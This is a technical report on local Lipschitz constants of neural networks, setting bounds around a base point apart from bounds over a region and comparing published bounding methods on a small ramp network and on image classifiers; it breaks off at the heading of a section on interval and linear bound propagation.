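# Local Lipschitz constants of neural networks: bounding them around a point and over a region

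## Two kinds of local Lipschitz constant: around a point and over a region

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 5, a change of 0.1 in any input, in any direction, changes the output by at most 0.5. The constant became important for neural networks because changes to an image too small for a person to see could make a classifier produce a very different label. An upper bound on the constant limits how much any such change can affect the network's output.

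A single Lipschitz constant for all inputs is often too pessimistic, since a network can be steep far from the inputs that matter and almost flat near them. A local Lipschitz constant covers only part of the input space. One can define it by comparing a fixed input with the inputs around it, or by comparing every pair of inputs in a region. Papers call either quantity the local Lipschitz constant, often without mentioning the other, although the two can differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

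### Networks, norms and the Jacobian

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result, though the last layer usually omits the activation. A neuron's pre-activation is its value before the activation function is applied. The most common activation in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as relu(y) = max(0, y), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into pieces, and on each piece the network multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant vector.

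These Lipschitz constants bound how much a network's output changes when its input changes and its weights stay fixed. Each setting of the weights has its own constant. Separate Lipschitz constants bound how much the output or the training loss changes when the weights change.

A norm, written ‖·‖, measures the size of a change in a vector. The 2-norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and the ∞-norm is the largest of those absolute values. The Lipschitz constant can depend heavily on the choice of norm. For example, a function that adds up the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image has Lipschitz constant 28 when the input change is measured in the 2-norm, 784 in the ∞-norm and 1 in the 1-norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), allows different norms for the input and the output, and uses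 the 2-norm for both unless it states otherwise. The norm of a matrix M is the greatest length that Mv can have when v has length 1. For the 2-norm this is the largest singular value of M, which many papers call the spectral norm.

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For a tiny change v, the output moves by about J(x)v, so ‖J(x)‖ is the steepest rate of change at x. ReLU has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative, but the kinks fill no volume, and a generalised Jacobian can be used there when a proof needs one. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, start from Rademacher's classical theorem that a function with a finite Lipschitz constant has a Jacobian almost everywhere, and that the constant over the whole space is the supremum of the Jacobian's norm. The supremum is the smallest number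 that none of the norms exceeds, which is their maximum if they reach it.

### Three constants

The global constant compares every pair of inputs in the whole input space:

L = sup ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x ≠ x′.

The regional constant takes the same ratio over pairs from a set X:

L(X) = sup ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x ≠ x′ in X.

The base-point constant pins one member of the pair to a chosen input x0, the base point:

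L(x0, X) = sup ‖f(x) − f(x0)‖ / ‖x − x0‖, over all x ≠ x0 in X.

For a function of one variable, the regional constant is the absolute slope of the steepest line through any two points of its graph over X. The base-point constant is the absolute slope of the steepest line through one particular point of the graph and any other.

Some authors call any number that satisfies the inequality "a Lipschitz constant". Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, reserve the term for the smallest such number and call anything larger an upper bound, which is clearer. A sound bound is a number proved to be at least as large as the true constant. Most of the literature is about sound bounds because computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with two layers.

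### The ramp network

A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to separate the constants:

f(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x − 1).

The ramp network's output is 0 up to x = −1, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and stays at 2 after that. Its global Lipschitz constant is 1, the slope of the rise.

If the base point is −2 and X extends 1.5 to either side, from −3.5 to −0.5, the Jacobian at the base point is 0 because the graph is flat there. Only inputs above −1 change the output. For those inputs, the ratio of output change to input change, measured from the base point, is (x + 1)/(x + 2). This ratio grows with x, so its maximum over X is at x = −0.5, where it equals 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The regional constant is 1, because the graph has slope 1 between −1 and −0.5.

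With the base point at 3 and a radius of 2.5, the region runs from 0.5 to 5.5. The output is 2 at the base point and 1.5 at the edge at 0.5, which again gives the largest change in output per unit of distance from the base point. The constant around the point is therefore 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. The regional constant is again 1, because part of the rise lies inside the region.

| Base point | Radius | Region | Norm of Jacobian at base point | Base-point constant | Regional constant | Global constant |
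|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.5 to −0.5 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 5.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The fractions come from individual neurons. Around −2, the pre-activation x + 1 of one hidden neuron runs from −2.5 to 0.5. A ReLU neuron is unstable if its pre-activation can take either sign within the region, so this one is unstable. The other neuron, with pre-activation x − 1, stays below zero and contributes nothing. The tangent slope of an activation function is its derivative at one point, and for the unstable neuron it is 0 in part of the region and 1 in the rest. A chord slope is the slope of the line that joins the activation's value at the base point to its value somewhere else. The steepest chord here goes from pre-activation −1 to 0.5 and has slope 1/3. The regional constant depends on the full tangent slope because both inputs are free to move and can sit close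 together on the steep part. The constant around −2 depends only on chord slopes because one input is fixed there.

Around x = 3, the neuron with pre-activation x + 1 is always on and has slope 1. The neuron with pre-activation x − 1 is unstable. Its pre-activation is 2 at x = 3, and its chord slopes from there lie between 0.8 and 1. The network subtracts this neuron, so the overall slope lies between 0 and 0.2. The upper limit of 0.2 comes from the neuron's smallest chord slope, so a method that tracks only each neuron's largest slope will miss it.

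### How the constants are ordered

Let X contain at least a small ball around x0, and let f be differentiable at x0. Then

‖J(x0)‖ ≤ L(x0, X) ≤ L(X) ≤ L.

For any unit vector v and small enough t > 0, the point x0 + tv lies in X, so the ratio ‖f(x0 + tv) − f(x0)‖ / t is at most L(x0, X). As t shrinks to 0, this ratio tends to ‖J(x0)v‖, so ‖J(x0)v‖ is also at most L(x0, X). The norm of the Jacobian is the largest value of ‖J(x0)v‖ over all unit vectors v, so it is at most L(x0, X) too. The other two inequalities hold because the pairs that contain x0 are among the pairs in X, which are among all pairs, and adding pairs cannot lower a supremum.

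Avant and Morgansen point out that the Jacobian estimates sensitivity but generally guarantees nothing. This is because the Jacobian can differ from the base-point constant. On the ramp network, the Jacobian is 0 at both base points, yet the output changes within the region.

The regional constant can be arbitrarily larger than the base-point constant. At base point −2 with radius 1.01, the base-point constant is about 0.0099 and the regional constant is 1. Enlarging the region does not close the gap. Even when X is the whole input space, the steepest chord from −2 ends at x = 1 and has slope 2/3, so the base-point constant is only 2/3. The two constants coincide when no neuron is unstable over the region, because the network is then affine on X and has the same Jacobian everywhere. In practice this happens in very small regions. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, found that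 their regional bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre as the ball shrinks.

Regional constants grow towards the global one as the region widens. *ExLipBaB* (2026) gives a method for computing the constant of a piecewise linear network exactly. In one of its examples, the regional constant was 3.32 when every input coordinate stayed within 0.1 of zero, and it reached the global value of 4.23 when the coordinates could vary by 1.

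A regional constant is also the supremum of base-point constants, L(X) = sup L(x0, X) over x0 in X, because comparing all pairs amounts to comparing each x0 with every other point in X. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result for a domain that is closed, bounded and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points). On such a domain, comparing each input only with those within a distance ε of it gives the same constant, however small ε is. Their proof divides the segment between two inputs into steps no longer than ε. The ratio for each step is at most the largest short-range constant, so by the triangle inequality the ratio for the whole segment is too.

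This result requires the region to be convex, but the ordering above does not. For example, the ramp network is flat on each of the intervals from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3, so every short-range constant is 0 on the region made up of these two intervals. But the inputs −1 and 1 have outputs 0 and 2, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1. Luo and colleagues also require convexity for the formula that equates the Lipschitz constant with the largest gradient norm. The balls and boxes used in the literature on local bounds are convex.

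So on a convex region, a large constant always comes from steep changes between nearby inputs, and comparing distant inputs can miss them. Zou and colleagues measured this on the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Among a million random pairs of photographs from the ImageNet collection, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.00732. Among 500 photographs, the largest norm of the network's local linearisation was 1.44, nearly 200 times as much. Both numbers are lower estimates of the regional constant over all possible images, and the first is far too low.

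### One name for different quantities

Avant and Morgansen define the "local Lipschitz constant" with respect to a nominal input and a set of possible inputs, so it is the base-point constant L(x0, X). Zou and colleagues also measure their local constant from one input, over a neighbourhood of radius ε. Xu and Sivaranjani use the same term for the smallest number that satisfies the Lipschitz bound for all pairs of points in a region. Their region is a ball, and its centre only specifies where the ball is. The local constant in the review by Luo and colleagues is also regional.

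In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues define "local Lipschitzness at a point" over all pairs x, x′ in a ball around x0. The quantity is therefore regional, which makes this the phrase most likely to mislead. They contrast it with the more common form of local robustness, which compares each x in the ball only with x0. They say the all-pairs property is harder to prove because it relates two arbitrary runs of the network, and tools for checking a single run against a fixed condition are more mature.

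Variational analysis, which studies how solutions of optimisation problems respond to changes, distinguishes the calmness modulus from the Lipschitz modulus. *Lipschitz behavior of the robust regularization* (2008) defines the calmness modulus at a point using ratios measured from that point as the neighbourhood shrinks. It associates the Lipschitz modulus with Lipschitz continuity, which it describes as the more stringent property. Work on neural networks has not adopted these terms. Even "global" can refer to only part of a space. Luo and colleagues call a function globally Lipschitz if the inequality holds for all pairs of points in its domain, which may be a proper subset of the space.

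A reader can reliably tell which constant a paper means by counting the inputs that are free to vary in the defining inequality. A base-point constant has one fixed input and one free input, while a regional constant has two free inputs. The words "local", "at" and "around" do not distinguish the two, and neither does a ball with a named centre. If only code is available, it can be tested on the ramp network. A program that returns a number below 1 for base point −2 and radius 1.5 cannot be computing a sound bound on the regional constant.

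A sound bound on L(X) is also a sound bound on L(x0, X), though it may be loose. Certifying a classifier's answer at x0 requires only the base-point constant, because it compares x0 with the points around it. But a base-point bound may not hold for arbitrary pairs of points in X. The ramp network has L(−2, X) = 1/3, yet between −0.9 and −0.5 its output changes by as much as its input. By the triangle inequality, the outputs at two inputs x and x′ in X differ by at most L(x0, X) times the sum of their distances from x0, which can be large even when x and x′ are close together.

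### Composition and the norm-product bound

A network is a chain of layers, and most methods bound it by treating parts of the chain separately. Let f apply g and then h. Avant and Morgansen prove that

L_f(x0, X) ≤ L_g(x0, X) · L_h(g(x0), g(X)),

where the subscript names the function and g(X) is the set of values that g takes on X. The base point moves along with the data: the constant of h starts from g(x0), the image of the original base point. For the proof, multiply and divide the ratio for f by ‖g(x) − g(x0)‖. This splits it into a ratio for g measured from x0 and a ratio for h measured from g(x0), and each is at most its own supremum. Inputs with g(x) = g(x0) cause no difficulty, because f does not change there. Regional constants obey the same rule with both members of the pair free.

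The exact set g(X) is usually hard to describe, but two further facts from the same paper allow a ball to replace it. First, enlarging a set can never lower a base-point constant, so any set that contains g(X) still gives an upper bound. Second, if X lies within distance ε of x0, then g(X) lies within distance ε · L_g(x0, X) of g(x0). The ball of that radius around g(x0) therefore contains g(X) and can be used in its place to bound the next layer.

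On the ramp network, g produces the two hidden values and h subtracts one from the other. At base point −2 with radius 1.5, g has base-point constant 1/3. Only one hidden value changes, so h has constant 1 on g(X), and the product equals the true value. At base point 3 with radius 2.5, the constants are √2 for g and about 0.156 for h, so the product is 0.221, while the true value is 0.2. The product is slightly too large because it multiplies two maximum ratios that occur at different inputs. The ratio for g is largest at inputs above 1, and the ratio for h is largest at 0.5.

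Applying the rule to global constants gives the simplest bound of all. The constant of the map Wx + b is ‖W‖, since the bias cancels from every difference, and the constant of ReLU is 1. The global constant of a network with K layers is therefore at most

‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖,

the norm-product bound. Xu and Sivaranjani, who credit it to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, call it highly conservative. The ramp network has a first weight matrix with the column (1, 1) and a second with the row (1, −1). Each has 2-norm √2, so the bound is 2, twice the true global constant; the 1-norm and the ∞-norm also give 2.

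Scaman and Virmaux attribute this kind of looseness to misalignment between layers. The product is exact only if the direction one layer stretches most lines up, after the activation, with the direction the next layer responds to most. In the ramp network, the first layer sends any change in its input along (1, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, −1), the direction the second layer responds to most. The network's output therefore changes only where the ReLU switches one neuron off.

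The tightness ratio of an upper bound is the bound divided by the true constant, or by the best lower bound if the true constant is unknown. The norm-product bound has a ratio of 2 for the ramp network's global constant and ratios of 6 and 10 for the two base-point constants. The looseness multiplies with depth. For the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, Zou and colleagues obtained a product of 2,510, about 1,700 times their largest local value of 1.44. These figures are Lipschitz constants, but their paper uses "Lipschitz bound" for the square of the constant, so its figures need to be checked before any comparison.

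The product of weight norms alone is a valid bound only if every other operation in the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Luo and colleagues give constants of about 1.13 for GELU and 1.1 for Swish, two smooth relatives of ReLU. With ten GELU layers, the product must therefore be multiplied by about 3.4. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of an image, can also have a constant above 1. Scaman and Virmaux list its constant as 1, but Avant and Morgansen show that this holds only when the windows do not overlap. When windows three pixels wide move two pixels at a time, one pixel can be the largest in four windows at once, and the constant is 2.

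## Closed-form bounds around a base point

Base-point constants multiply under composition, so bounding each layer also bounds the whole network. Avant and Morgansen (2021) give a closed-form bound for a ReLU layer in the 2-norm and use it in an algorithm that passes through the network once. They had already bounded such layers in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) and tested the result on AlexNet. The 2021 paper extends the experiments to VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights.

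### The algorithm

A ReLU layer computes relu(Ax + b). Suppose its inputs lie within distance ε of x0, which in a deeper layer stands for the value that the original base point produces there. Some entries of the input may stay at zero throughout the region because earlier neurons cannot switch on. A diagonal matrix D keeps track of them, with 0 for each such entry and 1 for every other. At the network's input, D is the identity matrix. For each ReLU layer the algorithm takes these steps:

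1. Compute the pre-activations at the base point, y0 = Ax0 + b.
2. Compute the top of each neuron's range, ȳ_i = y0_i + ε‖a_i D‖, where a_i is row i of A. The pre-activation rises fastest when the input moves in the direction of a_i D, and a move of length ε raises it by ε times the length of that vector.
3. Compute the ratio r_i = (relu(ȳ_i) − relu(y0_i)) / (ȳ_i − y0_i), or set it to 0 if the pre-activation cannot move.
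4. Put the ratios on the diagonal of a matrix R and take ‖RAD‖ as the layer's bound.
5. Form D for the next layer, with a 0 for every neuron whose ȳ_i is zero or negative.
6. Multiply ε by the layer's bound to get the radius for the next layer, and multiply the running bound on the network by the same number.

The ratio in step 3 is the slope of the ReLU's chord from the base point to the top of the range. Avant and Morgansen prove that a ReLU's chord slope from a fixed point never decreases as the other end moves up, so the slope is largest at the top of the range. Each neuron's output therefore changes by at most r_i times the change in its pre-activation. Applying this to all neurons gives the bound ‖RAD‖.

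If a neuron is off at the base point x0 and stays off, r_i is 0. If it is off there but can switch on, r_i equals ȳ_i / (ȳ_i − y0_i), which lies between 0 and 1. If it is on at x0, r_i is 1 at every radius, even if the neuron switches off a short distance away, because a line between two points on the rising part of the ReLU has slope 1. Only neurons that are off at x0 can therefore tighten the bound, by shrinking or deleting rows of A and, when they stay off, by deleting columns of the next layer's matrix.

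For max pooling, the algorithm uses the global constant √n, where n is the largest number of windows that can share one pixel. With square windows k pixels wide that move s pixels at a time, n is k/s rounded up, then squared. A pooled output stays at zero if every pixel in its window does, so the algorithm can carry its record of zeros through pooling too. AlexNet has three pooling layers with overlapping windows. Each has a constant of 2, so together they multiply the network's bound by 8.

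The last layer usually has no ReLU. The published algorithm multiplies by ‖A‖ for this layer, but the zeros recorded in D still hold, so ‖AD‖ is also sound and can be smaller. The bound for the ramp network is exact only with this refinement.

In a large convolutional layer, A does not fit in memory. Avant and Morgansen obtain its rows in batches by applying the transposed convolution to unit vectors. They compute ‖RAD‖ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so a run that stops early slightly underestimates it, and a strict guarantee needs a margin for this error.

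### Results on image classifiers

Avant and Morgansen tested the algorithm on four classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), another for small photographs (CIFAR-10), AlexNet, and VGG-16. The bound was well below the product of the layers' norms at small radii and approached it at large ones, because r_i tends to 1 as the top of the range rises. These results are for example images, not averages over a test set.

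The base-point bound guaranteed that the predicted class would not change within a larger distance of each image than the global bound did. For the MNIST image, this distance rose from 0.00051 with the global bound to 0.052 with the base-point bound, a factor of about 100. For the CIFAR-10 image, it rose from 0.00039 to 0.0042, a factor of about 11.

In 2021, computing one bound at one radius on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card took 0.1 seconds for the MNIST network, 1 second for the CIFAR-10 network, 16 seconds for AlexNet and 52 minutes for VGG-16. Step 2 is the bottleneck in large layers because it needs every row of A. By comparison, SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's estimation method, had not finished on VGG-16 after 48 hours, and a semidefinite program ran out of memory on the larger networks. Avant and Morgansen called their bounds the tightest known for large networks as of 2021.

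Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, present the same constant as a new notion, the anchored Lipschitz constant, without citing Avant and Morgansen. Their work concerns smooth activations such as tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. For each neuron, they find the largest slope of any chord from the base point to another point on the activation's graph. For tanh, the steepest chord is tangent to the curve at its far end. This condition has no closed-form solution, so they solve it numerically in advance for a grid of base points and look the values up later. From a pre-activation of 2, the largest chord slope is just under 0.582, while the steepest tangent anywhere on tanh has slope 1.

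These slopes then replace the ratios r_i. The bound holds at every radius because the search for the steepest chord covers the whole real line. For a tanh neuron far out on either flat part, the steepest chord has a slope below 1, so strongly active neurons tighten the bound as well as strongly inactive ones, unlike in ReLU networks. On fully connected MNIST networks with three to six layers, Entesari and colleagues found that the anchored bounds, averaged over the test images, were significantly lower than the global ones.

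### Why multiplying norms can fail

On the ramp network at base point −2 with radius 1.5, the pre-activations are −1 and −3 at the base point and reach at most 0.5 and −1.5 within the radius. The ratios are 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, so the first layer's bound is 1/3. The second neuron stays off, so D deletes its column from the output weights (1, −1) and leaves a factor of 1. The product, 1/3, is exact. The published algorithm uses ‖A‖ in the last layer instead, which would give √2/3, or about 0.47.

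At base point 3 with radius 2.5, both neurons are on, with pre-activations 4 and 2. Both ratios are 1, and D removes nothing. Each layer contributes a factor of √2, so the bound is 2, which is no better than the global norm-product bound. It is twice the regional constant of 1 and ten times the true base-point constant of 0.2.

The loss comes from the same misalignment between layers that makes the norm-product bound loose. Near x = 3, the changes in the two hidden neurons cancel in the output, but taking the norm after each layer discards the direction that makes them cancel.

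The bound can stay loose even as the region shrinks. As the radius tends to zero, r_i tends to 1 for neurons that are on at the base point and to 0 for those that are off, so the bound tends to the product of the norms of the submatrices that connect active neurons. The Jacobian is the product of these submatrices, and its norm can be much smaller than the product of their norms. At x = 3, the Jacobian is 0 and the network's output is constant over any region of radius below 2, but the bound is 2 for every radius.

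### Chord slopes with their signs

The remedy is to multiply all the matrices before taking a norm. The author derived the identity below and the bound that follows from it, and neither is a published result.

Take any input x and the base point x0. Let y_i and y0_i be the pre-activations of neuron i at these two inputs, and let σ be its activation function. The neuron's chord slope is

s_i = (σ(y_i) − σ(y0_i)) / (y_i − y0_i).

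If the two pre-activations are equal, any number can serve as s_i. By this definition, the neuron's output changes by exactly s_i times the change in its pre-activation. Collect the chord slopes of layer k in a diagonal matrix S_k. The biases cancel from every difference, so the change in the layer's pre-activations is W_k times the change in the previous layer's output. Repeating this for all K layers gives

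f(x) − f(x0) = W_K S_(K−1) W_(K−1) … S_1 W_1 (x − x0).

The product has the same form as the chain rule for the Jacobian, with chord slopes in place of tangent slopes. Unlike the Jacobian, it gives the exact change in output at any distance from x0. The slopes depend on x, but if each one stays within a known interval over the region, the base-point constant is at most the largest norm the matrix product can have with slopes from those intervals.

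Let a ReLU's pre-activation y range from l to u over the region. The chord slope never falls as y rises, so it is smallest at l and largest at u. If the neuron is on at the base point and can switch off within the region, its chord slope lies between y0/(y0 − l) and 1. Avant and Morgansen's method uses only the upper end of this interval.

At base point 3 with radius 2.5, the chord slope of the first hidden neuron is 1 and that of the second lies in [0.8, 1], so the matrix product s_1 − s_2 lies between 0 and 0.2. The bound is therefore 0.2, which equals the true constant. At base point −2 with radius 1.5, the first slope lies in [0, 1/3] and the second is 0, so the bound is 1/3, which is also exact.

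In a deep network with one output, the same calculation runs backward from the output weights. At each layer, it multiplies each entry by the interval of its neuron's chord slope, then multiplies the resulting row of intervals by the previous weight matrix, until each input coordinate has an interval. Replacing every interval by its largest absolute value and taking the length of that vector gives a sound bound in the 2-norm. A network with several outputs has one such row per output, and the norm of the matrix of largest absolute values bounds the constant.

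Interval arithmetic treats the slopes as independent, which is not always true. At base point −2 with radius 5, both neurons can switch on, with chord slopes in [0, 0.8] and [0, 0.4], so the intervals give an upper bound of 0.8 on the difference. But the first slope reaches 0.8 only at x = 3, where the second is 0.4. The steepest chord of the whole network has slope 2/3.

| Base point | Radius | True base-point constant | Avant and Morgansen, with ‖AD‖ in the last layer | Intervals of chord slopes | True regional constant |
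|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| −2 | 5 | 2/3 | 1.26 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |

At small enough radii, the interval bound for a single output correctly reduces to the norm of the Jacobian. This happens once the computed pre-activation ranges rule out a sign change in any neuron, which fixes every chord slope at 0 or 1 and makes the matrix product equal the Jacobian. In a deep network the radius may have to be very small, because the computed ranges are usually wider than the true ones.

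The identity also holds between two free inputs x and x′, but the chords of an unstable ReLU can then have any slope from 0 to 1, since both ends can lie on the same side of the kink. With these wider intervals, the calculation gives 1, the regional constant, for both base points in the running example.

### Offset sectors in control theory

Control engineers have used intervals of chord slopes to prove that a system returns to an equilibrium, a state at which it can rest. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, do this for systems controlled by a neural network, such as an inverted pendulum, with the equilibrium as the base point.

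Their central tool is the offset local sector. Let ν be a neuron's pre-activation and ν* its value at the equilibrium, and write Δν = ν − ν* and Δφ = φ(ν) − φ(ν*) for an activation φ. The activation satisfies the offset local sector [α, β] if

(Δφ − αΔν)(βΔν − Δφ) ≥ 0

for every ν in a given range. Dividing by (Δν)² turns the condition into (s − α)(β − s) ≥ 0, where s is the chord slope from ν*. The inequality therefore states that every chord slope from the equilibrium lies between α and β. Yin and colleagues do not use the condition to bound a Lipschitz constant, and the link to the matrix identity above is again the author's own.

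For tanh, Yin and colleagues take α as the smaller of the two chord slopes to the ends of the range. They set β to 1 and note that a tighter value is possible. Entesari and colleagues' search for the steepest chord gives one. Consider a tanh neuron whose pre-activation is 2 at the base point and ranges from 1 to 3. The steepest chord from the base point ends outside this range, so the steepest chord within the range ends at 1 and has slope 0.202. The shallowest ends at 3 and has slope 0.031. The tangent slopes over the same range run from 0.010 to 0.420. The neuron therefore has a base-point constant of 0.202 and a regional constant of 0.420.

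Writing the interval as a quadratic inequality has a practical benefit. Yin and colleagues multiply each neuron's inequality by a nonnegative weight, add them up, and let a semidefinite program (an optimisation over matrices) choose the weights. This keeps the relations between neurons that separate norms would discard. The ramp network at base point 3 is small enough to do by hand. Let d be the change in input, w the change in the second neuron's output and e = d − w the change in the network's output. The sector [0.8, 1] for the second neuron becomes (0.2d − e)e ≥ 0. Since

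0.04d² − e² = (0.2d − e)² + 2(0.2d − e)e,

and neither term on the right is negative, |e| is at most 0.2|d|. The weight 2 on the sector inequality is the one that gives the exact constant.

The sectors depend on the equilibrium, so they must be recomputed for each new one. This limitation applies in *Offset-free setpoint tracking*, which extends the approach to controllers that must hold a chosen output.

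 According to *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020), a different target value generally means recalculating the sector bounds.

Control theory also has a counterpart to the regional constant. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses incremental quadratic constraints, which restrict φ(x) − φ(y) for every x in one set and every y in another. The constraint covers every pair of points in the region if both sets are the whole region, but only pairs that include the base point if the second set contains just that point.

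### Curvature bounds for smooth activations

With a smooth activation, the Jacobian at the base point x0 and a limit on how fast the Jacobian changes together give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant near x0. Suppose that ‖J(x) − J(x0)‖ ≤ M‖x − x0‖ for every x in a ball of radius r around x0. The number M bounds the network's curvature. ReLU networks have no finite M across a kink, because the Jacobian jumps there.

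Let δ = x − x0. The change in output is the integral of J(x0 + tδ)δ as t runs from 0 to 1. At stage t the Jacobian's norm is at most ‖J(x0)‖ + Mt‖δ‖. The average of t over the path is 1/2, so

‖f(x) − f(x0)‖ ≤ (‖J(x0)‖ + M‖δ‖/2) ‖δ‖.

Dividing by ‖δ‖ and using ‖δ‖ ≤ r gives a bound on the base-point constant:

L(x0, X) ≤ ‖J(x0)‖ + Mr/2.

The regional constant on a ball is the supremum of the Jacobian's norm, with no averaging, so

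L(X) ≤ ‖J(x0)‖ + Mr.

Entesari and colleagues prove the inequality with the factor 1/2 for the difference between two class scores. The restatement as a base-point constant and the corresponding result for a region are short derivations original to this report.

We can check the bounds on the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x0 = 2 its slope is 0.105, and its second derivative never exceeds 1/(6√3), or about 0.096, in absolute value. For r = 1 the bounds are 0.153 around the point and 0.201 over the region. The true values are 0.150, the slope of the steepest chord from 2 (which ends at x = 1), and 0.197, the slope of the steepest tangent between 1 and 3. Both bounds are within about 2.5% of these values.

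Both derivations compare the Jacobian only with its value at x0, so M can be a base-point constant of the Jacobian. Entesari and colleagues call this the anchored curvature constant. For the sigmoid between 1 and 3, it is about 0.092, which improves the two bounds to 0.151 and 0.197.

Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, work out when the curvature bound pays off for a network with a single output. In the 2-norm it is at least as good as a known Lipschitz bound L if

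r ≤ 2(L − ‖J(x0)‖)/M.

For the sigmoid at 2, with L set to its global constant of 0.25, the limit is a radius of about 3. Measuring the input change in the ∞-norm multiplies the curvature term by the number of inputs, which makes the method much weaker for images.

### Bounding the curvature of a deep network

In a single layer Gφ(Wx), the Jacobian is G diag(φ′(Wx)) W, and only the middle factor changes with x. Entesari and colleagues bound the Jacobian's rate of change in the 2-norm by the product of ‖G‖, ‖W‖, the largest 2-norm of any row of W, and the maximum absolute slope of φ′. For tanh, that slope is 4/(3√3), or about 0.77.

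For a network that applies g and then h, let L_g and L_h be Lipschitz bounds and M_g and M_h curvature bounds. The composition has curvature at most

M_h L_g² + L_h M_g.

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the composition h ∘ g is the Jacobian of h, evaluated at the output of g, times the Jacobian of g. The first term of the bound on its Lipschitz constant accounts for the change in the Jacobian of h. This term contains L_g twice because L_g limits both how far g moves the point where the Jacobian of h is evaluated and the size of the Jacobian of g that multiplies it. The second term accounts for the change in the Jacobian of g. The rule adds one layer at a time, starting from the input. Any sound method can supply the Lipschitz bounds it needs, and Entesari and colleagues use LipLT, a closed-form method for global constants.

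The square makes curvature bounds grow quickly with depth. If every layer has a Lipschitz bound of 2 and a curvature bound of 1, the Lipschitz bounds after one to four layers are 2, 4, 8 and 16, while the curvature bounds are 1, 6, 28 and 120. In Entesari and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the plotted Lipschitz bounds are between about 8 and 13, and the curvature bounds are between about 300 and 1,000. Sharifi and Fazlyab's condition implies that curvature bounds of that size can improve on the Lipschitz bounds only at radii below about 0.09.

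An anchored version of the composition rule replaces some global quantities with values at the base point. One copy of L_g becomes the norm of g's Jacobian at x0, the other becomes the base-point constant of g, and the two curvature bounds become anchored ones. L_h must still bound the Jacobian of h over the whole region, because the proof evaluates that Jacobian at the moved point.

Sharifi and Fazlyab bound the second derivatives directly. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, the matrix of second derivatives is a sum over neurons. Each term is the product of the neuron's output weight, φ″ at its pre-activation, and a fixed matrix built from its input weights. They bound φ″ over the region and choose the upper or lower end according to the sign of the output weight, which gives matrices that bound the true one from above and below. For deeper networks, they bound only the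 norm of the matrix. Each hidden layer contributes the squared Lipschitz bound of the layers before it, times the largest product of a neuron's curvature and the output's sensitivity to that neuron.

Training can make curvature small enough to be useful. Entesari and colleagues added a penalty on the curvature bound while training CIFAR-10 classifiers. A network with six fully connected layers was then guaranteed to classify 52.1% of test images correctly under any change of length 36/255, compared with 42.7% for the same design trained with an earlier Lipschitz-based method. The gain was smaller for a design whose layers all have Lipschitz constant at most 1. Its guaranteed share rose from 45.0% to 46.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 57.2% to 53.2%. Because these comparisons involve separately trained networks, they combine the effect of a tighter bound with that of a smoother network.

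### Cost per base point

Avant and Morgansen's algorithm has to run again for every base point and every radius, since both affect the ranges, the ratios and the zeros. Only the row lengths of the first layer can be reused. Intervals of chord slopes must also be recalculated each time. For a network with one output, this takes a forward pass to find the ranges and a backward pass with intervals, which together require a small multiple of the computation for a gradient.

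With a global curvature bound M, most of the computation is done once for the whole network. Each new base point then needs only its Jacobian, which takes one backward pass for a single output. Changing the radius r only requires re-evaluating the final formula. Anchored or regional values of M are tighter but save less computation.

Computing M is fast if computing the Lipschitz bounds is. Entesari and colleagues estimate that the layer norms take about as much computation as a pass through the network, assuming one step of power iteration for each norm. LipLT takes more because it combines the weight matrices of many successive layers. In Sharifi and Fazlyab's tests on a controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the Lipschitz calculations took 0.06 seconds with products of norms, 0.16 seconds with a regional version of LipLT and 7.4 seconds with a semidefinite program.

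In the same tests, Sharifi and Fazlyab enclosed the possible states of a simulated quadrotor by splitting the input region into smaller and smaller boxes until the bounds were tight enough. With Lipschitz bounds alone, the search used 4.89 million boxes and took 679 seconds. Adding the gradient and curvature at each box's centre cut this to 0.93 million boxes and 386 seconds, even though the Lipschitz-only search used the more accurate constants from the semidefinite program.

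## Bounds over a region from interval and linear bound propagation

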